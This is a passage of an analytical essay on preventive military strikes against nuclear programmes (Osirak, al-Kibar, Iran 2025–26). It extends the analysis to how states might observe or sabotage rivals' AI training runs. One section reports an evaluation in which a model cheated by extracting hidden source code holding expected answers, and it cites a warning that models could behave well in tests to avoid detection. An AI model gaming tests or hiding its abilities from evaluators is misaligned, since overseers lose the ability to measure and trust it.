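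His argument also barely depends on the nuclear intelligence and would work just as well if Iran had no nuclear programme. That helps a government whose agencies had reported no rebuilding. Rubinstein adds that the war would pass the tests of necessity and proportionality anyway, because of the scale of the continuing threat. This again raises the questions of what the threat was and whether diplomacy had been exhausted. Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. The campaign group DAWN (2026) adds that a military build-up lasting weeks cannot have left "no moment for deliberation".

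The war had legal defenders outside government. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) called it preemptive self-defence against an imminent threat, a justification Rubinstein later chose not to rely on. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggested that the mild or even supportive reaction of some Western governments showed wider dissatisfaction with the law. Their critics say in Stanford FSI's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) that most experts regard the attack as a war of aggression.

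The Security Council responded very differently than it had in 1981. On 11 March it adopted Resolution 2817 (2026), which dealt with Iran's missile and drone attacks on Gulf states. The resolution is poor evidence that the Council thought the original attack lawful, because the United States could have vetoed any resolution condemning that attack.

### Asking the target to prove a negative

In its letter of June 2025, the United States argued that Iran's record gave "no basis to believe" its claims of peaceful intentions. Distrust was reasonable because Iran had hidden nuclear sites before. But a government that rejects every denial, as the United States did with Iraq in 2002, cannot treat the denials as evidence either way.

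Some demands on a rival are fair. Iran had promised under its safeguards agreement to declare its nuclear material, so the IAEA could properly ask where particular uranium had come from and where it was now. Iran could have answered with records and access. It could also have met the American demand to stop enriching beyond the level needed for power stations, and outsiders could have checked that it had stopped. But no document or inspection could have shown that its leaders would never want a bomb.

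Officials who say that a rival has failed to prove its innocence should be able to name the proof they would have accepted. They should also say whether the rival could have provided it before the attack, and what they would have done if it had.

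## Judging what a strike achieved and what it cannot undo

On 21–22 June 2025, American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Iran's nuclear sites. Satellite pictures taken two days later showed craters along the roads to the tunnel entrances at Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant deep underground near the city of Qom. The pictures didn't show whether the centrifuges inside still worked.

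A damage assessment is an estimate of what a strike destroyed and how long rebuilding will take. It is an intelligence estimate like those made before a strike, and it can go wrong in the same ways. The attacker may also know less than before, because the bombs have buried the evidence and the target has stopped letting outsiders in.

### Why early assessments conflict

Overhead images can show collapsed roofs, blocked entrances and wrecked power lines well. Analysts have to infer underground damage from the craters or rely on intercepted conversations and human sources. According to L'Orient Today's *U.S. strikes may have set back Iran nuclear program only months* (2025), analysts warned within days that satellite images would not necessarily reveal the extent of the damage at Fordow.

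Even clear pictures can fit several explanations. On 19 June, before the American strikes, satellites photographed trucks at Fordow. Later images showed the tunnel entrances sealed with dirt, and an imaging company's analyst told Fortune (2025) that some of the trucks had probably carried it. Other experts thought trucks could also have taken away Iran's enriched uranium. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, called this plausible because the uranium is stored in strong canisters that are fairly easy to move. Centrifuges are much harder to move without breaking.

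Analysts also need to know what was there before the attack. Estimates of Iran's ballistic missiles before the 2026 war ran from 2,500 to 6,000, Sullivan reports. By mid-April Iran had fired at least 1,850, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. Even if the bombing destroyed none, Iran had at most 650 left if it started with 2,500 and built no more, but could have had more than 4,000 if it started with 6,000. European and Gulf officials thought it still had solid reserves. About a month into the war, American sources had said that a third of the arsenal was destroyed and another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried, but Iran may be able to dig out buried missiles.

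Nearly everyone who comments on the damage has a stake in the answer. President Trump said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the Iranian sites, while his diplomats told the Security Council only that the strikes had "degraded" Iran's programme. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that anyone who doubted the destruction was trying to undermine the president. Trump's opponents had a political reason to doubt it. Iran might gain from looking crippled if it wanted to avoid another attack, or from looking unharmed if it wanted to show that attacks don't work, and it has good reason to keep the attackers guessing. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said in November 2026 that the IAEA probably wanted to visit the bombed sites to find out how well American weapons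 had worked.

Time removes some of these obstacles. Officials retire, scientists write memoirs, and investigators may get hold of the target's records. Israel's raid on Osirak has the longest record of this kind.

### What Osirak could have produced

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun to operate. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann.

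Israel had good reasons to suspect Iraq. Iraq had first asked France for a different type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, and France refused. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase of the French reactors "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

But the reactor that France did supply was poorly suited to making plutonium. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, collects estimates of how much it could have made. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and Iraq may not have been able to build a bomb that advanced. The times below are calculated from the estimated yearly amounts.

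| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |

Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

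Evading inspection would have been hard. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to come every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, would have noticed. France also planned to switch to a fuel enriched to about 7 percent instead of 93, which was less useful for making plutonium and could not itself be used in a bomb.

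Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, replied that Iraq could have kept the inspectors out on a pretext. It had done so for several months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed at the site throughout, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, has supported both sides. He co-wrote a 1998 article saying the Iraqis believed they could get round the inspections, but said in 2003 that it was "difficult to cheat using that reactor".

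Reiter's argument depends on France being willing to stop a lucrative project if it caught Iraq cheating. Nobody can be sure France would have done so, although its refusal to sell the more dangerous reactor is some evidence that it would. If Iraq had thrown out the foreigners instead, it would have lost its fuel supply and given Israel a clear warning.

### What Iraq did next

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam put more money and people into getting a bomb and moved the work out of sight. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but after ten years Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon.

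Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what the 1981 raid on Osirak interrupted. Reiter writes that Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, and that they planned to use plutonium from the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq wanted the reactor to gain experience it would need if it ever got a better, uninspected one. Reiter therefore thinks the raid enlarged an existing weapons project, while Braut-Hegghammer thinks it created one. Both think Iraq's programme was more dangerous after the raid than before it.

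American intelligence badly underestimated this same programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center summary of her research for policymakers, Braut-Hegghammer warns that a strike can give outsiders a false sense of security while pushing the work into secrecy. French technicians were reporting every day on Iraq's most important site before 1981, but by 1991 inspectors and intelligence agencies didn't know about the most important ones.

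### The case that the raid bought decisive time

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, the former CIA analyst who later argued for invading Iraq, was more careful. He accepted that the raid only set Iraq back, but argued that the delay left Saddam without a bomb during the war with Iran and when he invaded Kuwait, and that sanctions and inspections stopped him from getting one after 1991. Dick Cheney, who was defence secretary in 1991, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm".

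Braut-Hegghammer's research gives this view some support, since taking a slower route to a bomb is a delay. If Iraq wanted to use Osirak to gain experience for a later, uninspected reactor, the raid probably set back that plan too. Iraq might also have started a secret programme even without the raid. The revolution in Iran had already increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, and the two countries were at war when Israel struck.

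The raid kept Iraq from having a bomb in 1991 only if Iraq could otherwise have built one within ten years, using a reactor that was bad at making plutonium, while its fuel suppliers were watching. Reiter's evidence makes this unlikely. Iraq's secret programme nearly succeeded in the same period. The Gulf War stopped it, and Saddam provoked that war by invading Kuwait. If he had waited a few years, people might now remember the raid as the reason Iraq got the bomb.

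The verdict also depends on what Israel was trying to do. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, points out that the raid achieved Israel's stated aim of destroying the reactor before it started up. The raid could count as a failure if judged by the wider aim of making Israel safer over a longer period.

### Comparing the attacks

Osirak is a single case, and its outcome owed a lot to the invasion of Kuwait. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann study the attacks as a group to ask whether bombing nuclear facilities affects the spread of nuclear weapons. The cases in the table, with their immediate results, come from Fuhrmann's survey of the same history.

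| Attack | Immediate result |
|---|---|
| British commandos on a heavy-water plant in Norway, 1942 | Failed |
| Allied bombers on the same plant, 1943 | Set production back by a few months |
| Saboteurs on a ferry carrying its heavy water, 1944 | Sank the ferry |
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | Minor damage |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Destroyed the reactor |
| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr reactor, from 1984 | Damage varied from raid to raid |
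| United States on Iraq, 1991 | Heavy damage to some plants, none to others |
| United States on an Iraqi enrichment plant, 1993 | Significantly curtailed one method of enrichment |
| United States and Britain on Iraq, 1998 | Apparently hit only one plant relevant to nuclear work |
| Israel on al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Heavy damage to the reactor |

Strikes succeeded most clearly in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Each country had only one main facility and was not close to having a bomb. Germany's wartime programme also depended on a plant in Norway, but the Allies had to attack it repeatedly.

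A table like this shows only the immediate damage. Syria's programme never recovered, as far as anyone knows, but the country fell into civil war in 2011, so it is hard to know how much the raid contributed. In Iraq the damage was complete, but the programme grew afterwards. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote that neither programme was ever "fully resumed" after the Israeli raids. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this deeply misleading at best, because the claim omits what Iraq did between 1981 and 1991.

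Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state just starting out may find that rebuilding costs too much and that nobody will sell it new equipment. A state that already makes its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, has scientists and officials with a stake in continuing the programme, and now has a new reason to want a deterrent. States in between may or may not rebuild. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

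A strike that delays a rival's bomb can also make the rival more likely to build one. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a rival will decide to build a bomb, which would take four years without a strike and seven years after one. Over the next ten years, a rival that decided to build would have a bomb for six years without a strike, but only three after one. Without a strike, the expected time with a bomb is therefore 1.8 years (30 percent of six). By this measure, a strike leaves the attacker better off unless it raises the chance that the rival decides to build above 60 percent. Over 20 years, that limit falls to about 37 percent, because the delay is still three years but a rival that builds a bomb has it for longer.

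### Months or years: Iran in June 2025

The Defense Intelligence Agency finished its first report on the American strikes within days. Three people familiar with the report told Reuters that Iran could restart its nuclear programme within months, and one of them said it could take as little as one to two months. The bombs had caved in entrances and damaged infrastructure, but had not collapsed the underground buildings. The timing would depend on how quickly Iran could dig its way in and repair the power and water supplies. According to PBS, the report also found that the centrifuges were largely intact and that Iran had moved some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes.

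The White House called the conclusion "flat-out wrong". On 25 June the CIA's *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) said that new intelligence from a historically reliable source showed that several key facilities "would have to be rebuilt over the course of years". AP's *CIA chief told lawmakers Iran nuclear program set back years* (2025) reports that, to support this, Ratcliffe told lawmakers the strikes had destroyed Iran's only plant for converting uranium into metal, a step needed to make the core of a bomb.

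Both agencies could have been right, because restarting some work takes less time than rebuilding everything. A government worried about one bomb needs a third figure, which is how long Iran would take to build one by the quickest route it has left. If Iran could convert a small amount of uranium in a makeshift laboratory, losing the plant would delay a first bomb much less than it would delay an arsenal.

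Before June 2025, American agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months if it tried. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to nine months to a year, according to a Reuters report of 4 May 2026 in The Straits Times, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*. By those estimates, the strikes added about six months.

Reuters also reported that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, which was more damage than the Defense Intelligence Agency had first described. But the agencies estimated that this damage had added months, not years, to the time Iran needed to build a bomb. An official who read only the figures in June 2025 would have had to choose between two agencies. It would have been more useful to ask each agency what Iran would be able to do at the end of the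 period it named.

### The 2026 war and the time to a bomb

The same Reuters report said the estimate had not changed after two months of the war that began on 28 February 2026, even though stopping an Iranian bomb was one of the war's main stated purposes. The United States had aimed mostly at conventional forces, leaders and arms factories. Israel had hit several nuclear sites, but after June 2025 there may have been few important ones left that either country could easily destroy. Brewer said that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach.

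In May 2026, more than ten months after the American strikes, the agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. If Iran had started straight after the strikes, it would have been nearly finished by that estimate, so the agencies evidently did not think it had started. This fits the Director of National Intelligence's written statement in March that Iran had made no efforts to rebuild its enrichment capacity.

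The war may have done more than the estimate shows. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, argued that Iran had lost air defences it would need to protect a rush for a bomb. Israel had also killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, said this made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work: "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Intelligence agencies have no reliable way to convert lost experience into months of delay.

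Iran learned from the first attack, in June 2025. It gave provincial commanders more power to act alone and planned replacements for leaders who might be killed. According to Western assessments described by The Spokesman-Review, these changes limited the effect of the 2026 strikes on Iran's missiles and command. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a confidential CIA analysis in May still described Iran's stock of missiles and mobile launchers as formidable. An attacker that plans to strike again whenever its rival rebuilds should expect each strike to achieve less than the one before.

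The administration's claims were hard to reconcile. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) sets Trump's statement that the sites had been obliterated beside his claim, a few months later, that Iran was an imminent nuclear threat. Both could be true only if Iran had rebuilt very quickly or if what survived was enough for a bomb. His agencies had seen no rebuilding, but the enriched uranium had probably survived. In August he listed "the essential Denuclearization of Iran" among his achievements. PolitiFact's *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's 'essential denuclearization'* (2026) disputes that claim because of the uranium.

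### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that when the Israeli strikes began on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believed that about half of this uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to check. It has also lost track of some 8,600 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels.

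Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost every day. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that more than a year earlier it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium, meaning an unbroken record of where it is. The agency could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any of it. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out, this gap in monitoring is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

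Letting inspectors back in would not remove all the uncertainty. If 440.9 kilograms is enough for ten nuclear weapons, each needs about 44 kilograms. If Iran showed inspectors 400 kilograms and said the strikes had destroyed the other 40, they might have no way to tell whether that was true or Iran had hidden nearly enough for a weapon.

A new enrichment plant at Isfahan is an especially clear example of the information lost because of the attack. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. Nearly a year and a half later, they still did not know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in or whether it held any uranium, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026).

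Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged sites. This is reassuring about those sites, which satellites can watch, but much less reassuring about Iran as a whole, because a government that wanted a bomb after two attacks would have little reason to build it at a site under observation.

### The conflict in November 2026

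The heaviest fighting stopped with a truce on 7 April 2026, and by mid-June the two sides had a preliminary peace deal, but it did not hold. By July the United States was carrying out strikes again, and the exchanges between the two sides were growing deadlier. American analysts had concluded that the countries were stuck somewhere between peace and war, and that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) attributes this assessment to officials who spoke to the Washington Post.

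Weiss reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Trump repeatedly threatened to strike another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's case for building a weapon might be growing. On 12 November Trump suggested he did not need a deal to end the war, and talks about limits on Iran's nuclear work had not got under way.

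Three days later Gharibabadi said inspectors would not return to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors in (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran had admitted inspectors to the Bushehr power station, but not to any of the bombed sites since June 2025.

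### What nobody can rebuild

A state with money and engineers can replace the centrifuges, tunnels and power lines that a strike destroys, but many of the other losses are harder to reverse or permanent.

An attacker cannot undo the deaths a strike causes, including those it counts as an achievement. If Albright is right about know-how, killing scientists may have caused the most lasting delay to Iran's programme, but the attackers could never repair that harm if they turned out to be wrong about what Iran intended.

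Inspectors can return only if the target lets them, and a strike gives it reasons to refuse. Iran says that the United States and Israel used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and both attacks did follow critical IAEA findings. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that it had no duty to accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. The United States was also offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran claimed that this might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to promise that his staff would protect confidential information. An attacker's efforts to replace the information it has lost can make it harder for inspectors to return.

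The two governments already had little trust in each other, but even enemies must believe some of each other's promises to make a deal. Braut-Hegghammer argues that a strike can delay a programme but achieves little unless someone uses the delay to address the target's reasons for wanting a weapon. She notes that Iran, Iraq and Libya have all at some point offered to give up their nuclear capabilities in exchange for better relations with the United States. A strike makes such an offer harder for the target's leaders to defend at home.

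The strike may also influence other states' decisions about seeking weapons. Matthew Kroenig, an American strategist, wrote after the June 2025 strikes that leaders everywhere now had to expect that starting an illegal weapons programme might end in a "devastating confrontation with the Pentagon". The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disagrees. Some governments may well be frightened off, but others may hide their work better or finish a bomb before anyone notices, since the states that have been bombed did not yet have one. It will take years to find out which reaction is more common, and the governments that chose secrecy will be the hardest to count.

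A strike can destroy the best evidence of whether the threat was real. After Israel bombed al-Kibar, Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more about them. Before the raid, the CIA had been unsure whether Syria had a weapons programme, and much of the evidence that might have settled the question was in that building. The invasion of Iraq, despite the harm it did, let investigators search the whole country and discover that the intelligence had been wrong. An attacker that bombs a site from the air and leaves may never discover its mistake, so its next estimate may be no better.

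### How both sides can claim to be right

To know what a strike achieved, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, which is called the counterfactual, so people on both sides can fit almost any outcome to the view they started with:

| What happens after the strike | A supporter's explanation | A critic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
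| No bomb appears | The strike prevented it | None was coming |
| A bomb appears | It would have come sooner | The strike drove the rival to it |
| The rival rebuilds in secret | It always wanted a bomb | It now has a reason to want one |
| The rival does not rebuild | It is afraid of another strike | It never wanted a bomb |

Comparing states that were attacked with similar states that were not helps only a little in judging what a strike achieved, because attackers choose the rivals they think most determined. Those rivals would probably be more likely than the others to end up with a bomb even if strikes worked quite well. Fuhrmann mentions Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was on poor terms with Israel. Algeria was not attacked and has no bomb, but Israel left it alone partly because it looked less threatening than Iraq.

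The target's own records and witnesses are better evidence. Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer used memoirs by Iraqi scientists and testimony from defectors to base the argument about Osirak on fuel, inspections and orders rather than guesses about Saddam's intentions. Some defectors spoke in the 1990s, but other accounts came out only after the regime fell in 2003, more than 20 years after the raid. Witnesses can also be wrong or change their story, as Hamza did.

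Supporters and critics can make the argument more honest by writing down their predictions before the strike. A supporter who expects a five-year delay should say what the rival will be unable to do during that time, and a critic who expects the strike to backfire should say what the rival will start doing in response. Braut-Hegghammer came close to this in 2011, when she wrote that attacking Iran could speed up its acquisition of a nuclear weapon. By November 2026 nobody had publicly reported that Iran was building one. But Iran had kept inspectors away from the bombed sites for 17 months, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that it was not building a weapon than it would have been before the attack.

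## What a state could know about a rival's large training run

AI companies produce their models in training runs, which take weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. A government that expected the finished model to give a rival a decisive military advantage might fear the run as it would fear a nuclear weapons programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten to sabotage such projects, and that this mutual threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), could stop any state from seeking dominance. Before acting on the threat, a government would have to establish whether the run exists, what it is for, how near it is to producing a dangerous model, and whether force can stop it.

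A large training run needs chips, electricity, cooling, training data and software. The chips and the equipment that powers and cools them are bulky and expensive, so outsiders can often find them. The data, the software and the finished model are files, and anyone with access to the model can copy it to another country while the original stays in place. Once the run is over, the operator can use the chips for other work, and the building looks the same as before.

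### What satellites and sales figures show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of the world's AI data centres, covered 99 of them in November 2026. Together they could supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1.2 gigawatts and as much computing capacity as about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit.

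Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts get such figures from photographs. Chips give off so much heat that most modern AI data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to calculate how much heat they could remove, then use that to estimate how much power the chips could draw. They infer the number and type of chips from estimates of what the owner has bought. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from the fans, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

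Each step depends on the one before, as in the American analysts' reasoning about Iraq's tanker trucks. When Epoch's researchers first studied Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later identified the equipment correctly. If the mistake had produced a plausible figure, they would have had less reason to doubt it.

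Epoch has applied the same methods to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, analysts saw what looked like water vapour above one building's cooling towers in March 2026. They saw none above a second building, which still had a crane over it, so they judged that it was not yet fully running. By May, cars were parked outside the second building and its moving fans left coloured traces in the images, so they counted it as operational. In August they put the whole site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives Horinger 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, but the latest figures for the two sites give about 5.5 percent.

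Outsiders can also estimate how many chips exist. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world total in January 2026 was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on a database built from financial reports and analysts' estimates. Shortages can be even more useful than sales figures because they put a ceiling on production. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that Huawei struggles to get. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Such a ceiling holds even if there is a good deal of hidden activity, provided that the supply figures are right.

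The estimates are also incomplete. Epoch thinks its list of data centres covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but gives a range of 30 to 78 percent. Most of the sites on the list are in the United States, where many permits are public. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could add up to a lot of capacity. An intelligence service would presumably do better, with better satellites, intercepted messages and perhaps informants.

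The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images are better for following construction than for judging what happens in a finished building. In April 2025 the company building a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Images can expose an exaggerated claim in this way, but they can't show which chips are inside a building or what those chips are doing. According to the report, analysts probably couldn't reliably find large data centres without already knowing where to look, because many of the buildings look too ordinary.

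### From a building to a training run

Finding a data centre does not establish that a training run exists. Companies use the same sites to run experiments, train models and serve customers, and Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a site. Epoch concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went on experiments. A training run may also need more than one cluster of linked machines. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, saying that no single cluster had enough computing power for GPT-4.5, so the company had to use several.

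Outsiders may not know about a model even after its developer has finished training it. Fortune (2026) reports that a model OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named played a key role in the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without the attack, the public might never have heard of the model.

The purpose of a training run is harder to judge than the purpose of a nuclear site. Israel could infer a good deal about the purpose of the reactor at al-Kibar from its design, but a company that wanted to sell a coding assistant would build much the same data centre as a state that wanted a weapon. Secrecy is weak evidence of a military purpose, since companies also hide their plans from competitors. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, so its owner may not decide how to use it until after training.

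Because most data centres do ordinary work, even a good warning sign would produce many false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 large sites house the kind of run a government fears, and a warning sign, perhaps a pattern of power use, appears at 4 of those 5 sites but also at 19 of the other 95. Analysts would flag 23 sites, and only 4 of them, or 17 percent, would house such a run. That is far below the 60 percent threshold in the earlier strike example.

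### Computing power as a measure of progress

A government that knew a run was under way would want to know how capable the model would be. The obvious measure is the amount of computing used to train it, because models trained with more computing tend to be better. The main exception is GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but probably took less computing to train (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

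Training begins with a long pre-training stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In the second stage, post-training, the developer improves the model's performance on particular kinds of task. New methods that appeared around September 2024 made post-training much more productive. Epoch estimates that they allowed a developer to cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training as before.

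A foreign government watching for training runs that used at least as much computing as GPT-4.5 would probably have missed GPT-5. A government could also overestimate a model because its training run was large. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much computing as GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

It is not even clear what computing to count. If a developer uses a large model to write training material for a small one, the small model's total could arguably include the computing that went into the large one. It could also include experiments. Epoch thinks that GPT-5, with experiments included, probably took more computing than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

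Someone who had tracked OpenAI's total capacity would therefore have been less misled than someone who had measured the final run. Total capacity gives a government a rough idea of which rivals can compete over several years, but it is a poor guide to what a particular model will be able to do next month. Epoch expected the old pattern of larger runs to return with GPT-6, but an outside government can't know in advance which models will be exceptions.

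### What evaluators with access could not settle

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given it two versions of the model, access to the model's written reasoning, and answers to questions about risks. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

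| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, so evaluators can sometimes rule out an extreme ability in a model even when they cannot measure its actual ability. METR based that conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. A foreign government could follow the trend, but it would have to trust OpenAI's scores or get hold of the model.

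Even good access has limits. METR warns that a future model might behave well in tests because it has learned to avoid detection. It says the usual pre-release tests cannot check for this, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Developers can also be unsure what their own models can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have reached that level. On 1 September, the company said it believed Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to use them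 to attack many well-defended systems without human direction. Even with access to the model, its training records and the people who built it, OpenAI took 25 days to move from being unable to rule out these capabilities to believing that Astra had them.

If a rival government had demanded on 7 August that OpenAI prove Astra harmless, the company could not have done so. In this case the suspicion turned out to be right. But the developer of a harmless model might also have been unable to prove it, because a model's failure to do a task in a test shows only that it did not do the task with the tools, instructions and time the testers gave it.

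When Iraq had to prove that it had no nuclear weapons programme, inspectors could at least search for centrifuges. A dangerous ability in a model needs no extra building or equipment that inspectors could look for. If officials demand proof that a rival's model lacks such an ability, even the rival's own engineers may not know whether it does.

OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed its doubts. A developer that had said nothing would have looked safer to outsiders, so a government that treats such admissions as grounds for action gives other developers a reason to keep quiet.

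### What an attacker would need to know

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states could disrupt advanced AI development today, because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

But interrupting a run would not necessarily stop the developer from producing the dangerous model. The attacker would also need to know whether other sites were taking part, whether the developer had stored copies of the partly trained model elsewhere, and whether training had already finished. American planners missed some Iraqi nuclear plants in 1991, and a copied file is much easier to miss than a plant. The developer's staff would still know how to repeat the work. Replacing the buildings might not take long, since the largest AI data centres have gone from empty land to operation in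 under two years.

### The dispute over observability

Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could do this reliably. He argues that they would watch chips, computing power and data centres, but that a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data might matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

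Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that may be too quick for spies to report and leaders to consider. The work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying on them could cause a crisis, because information about a rival's progress can also help the spy's own country catch up. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that made its programme look less advanced.

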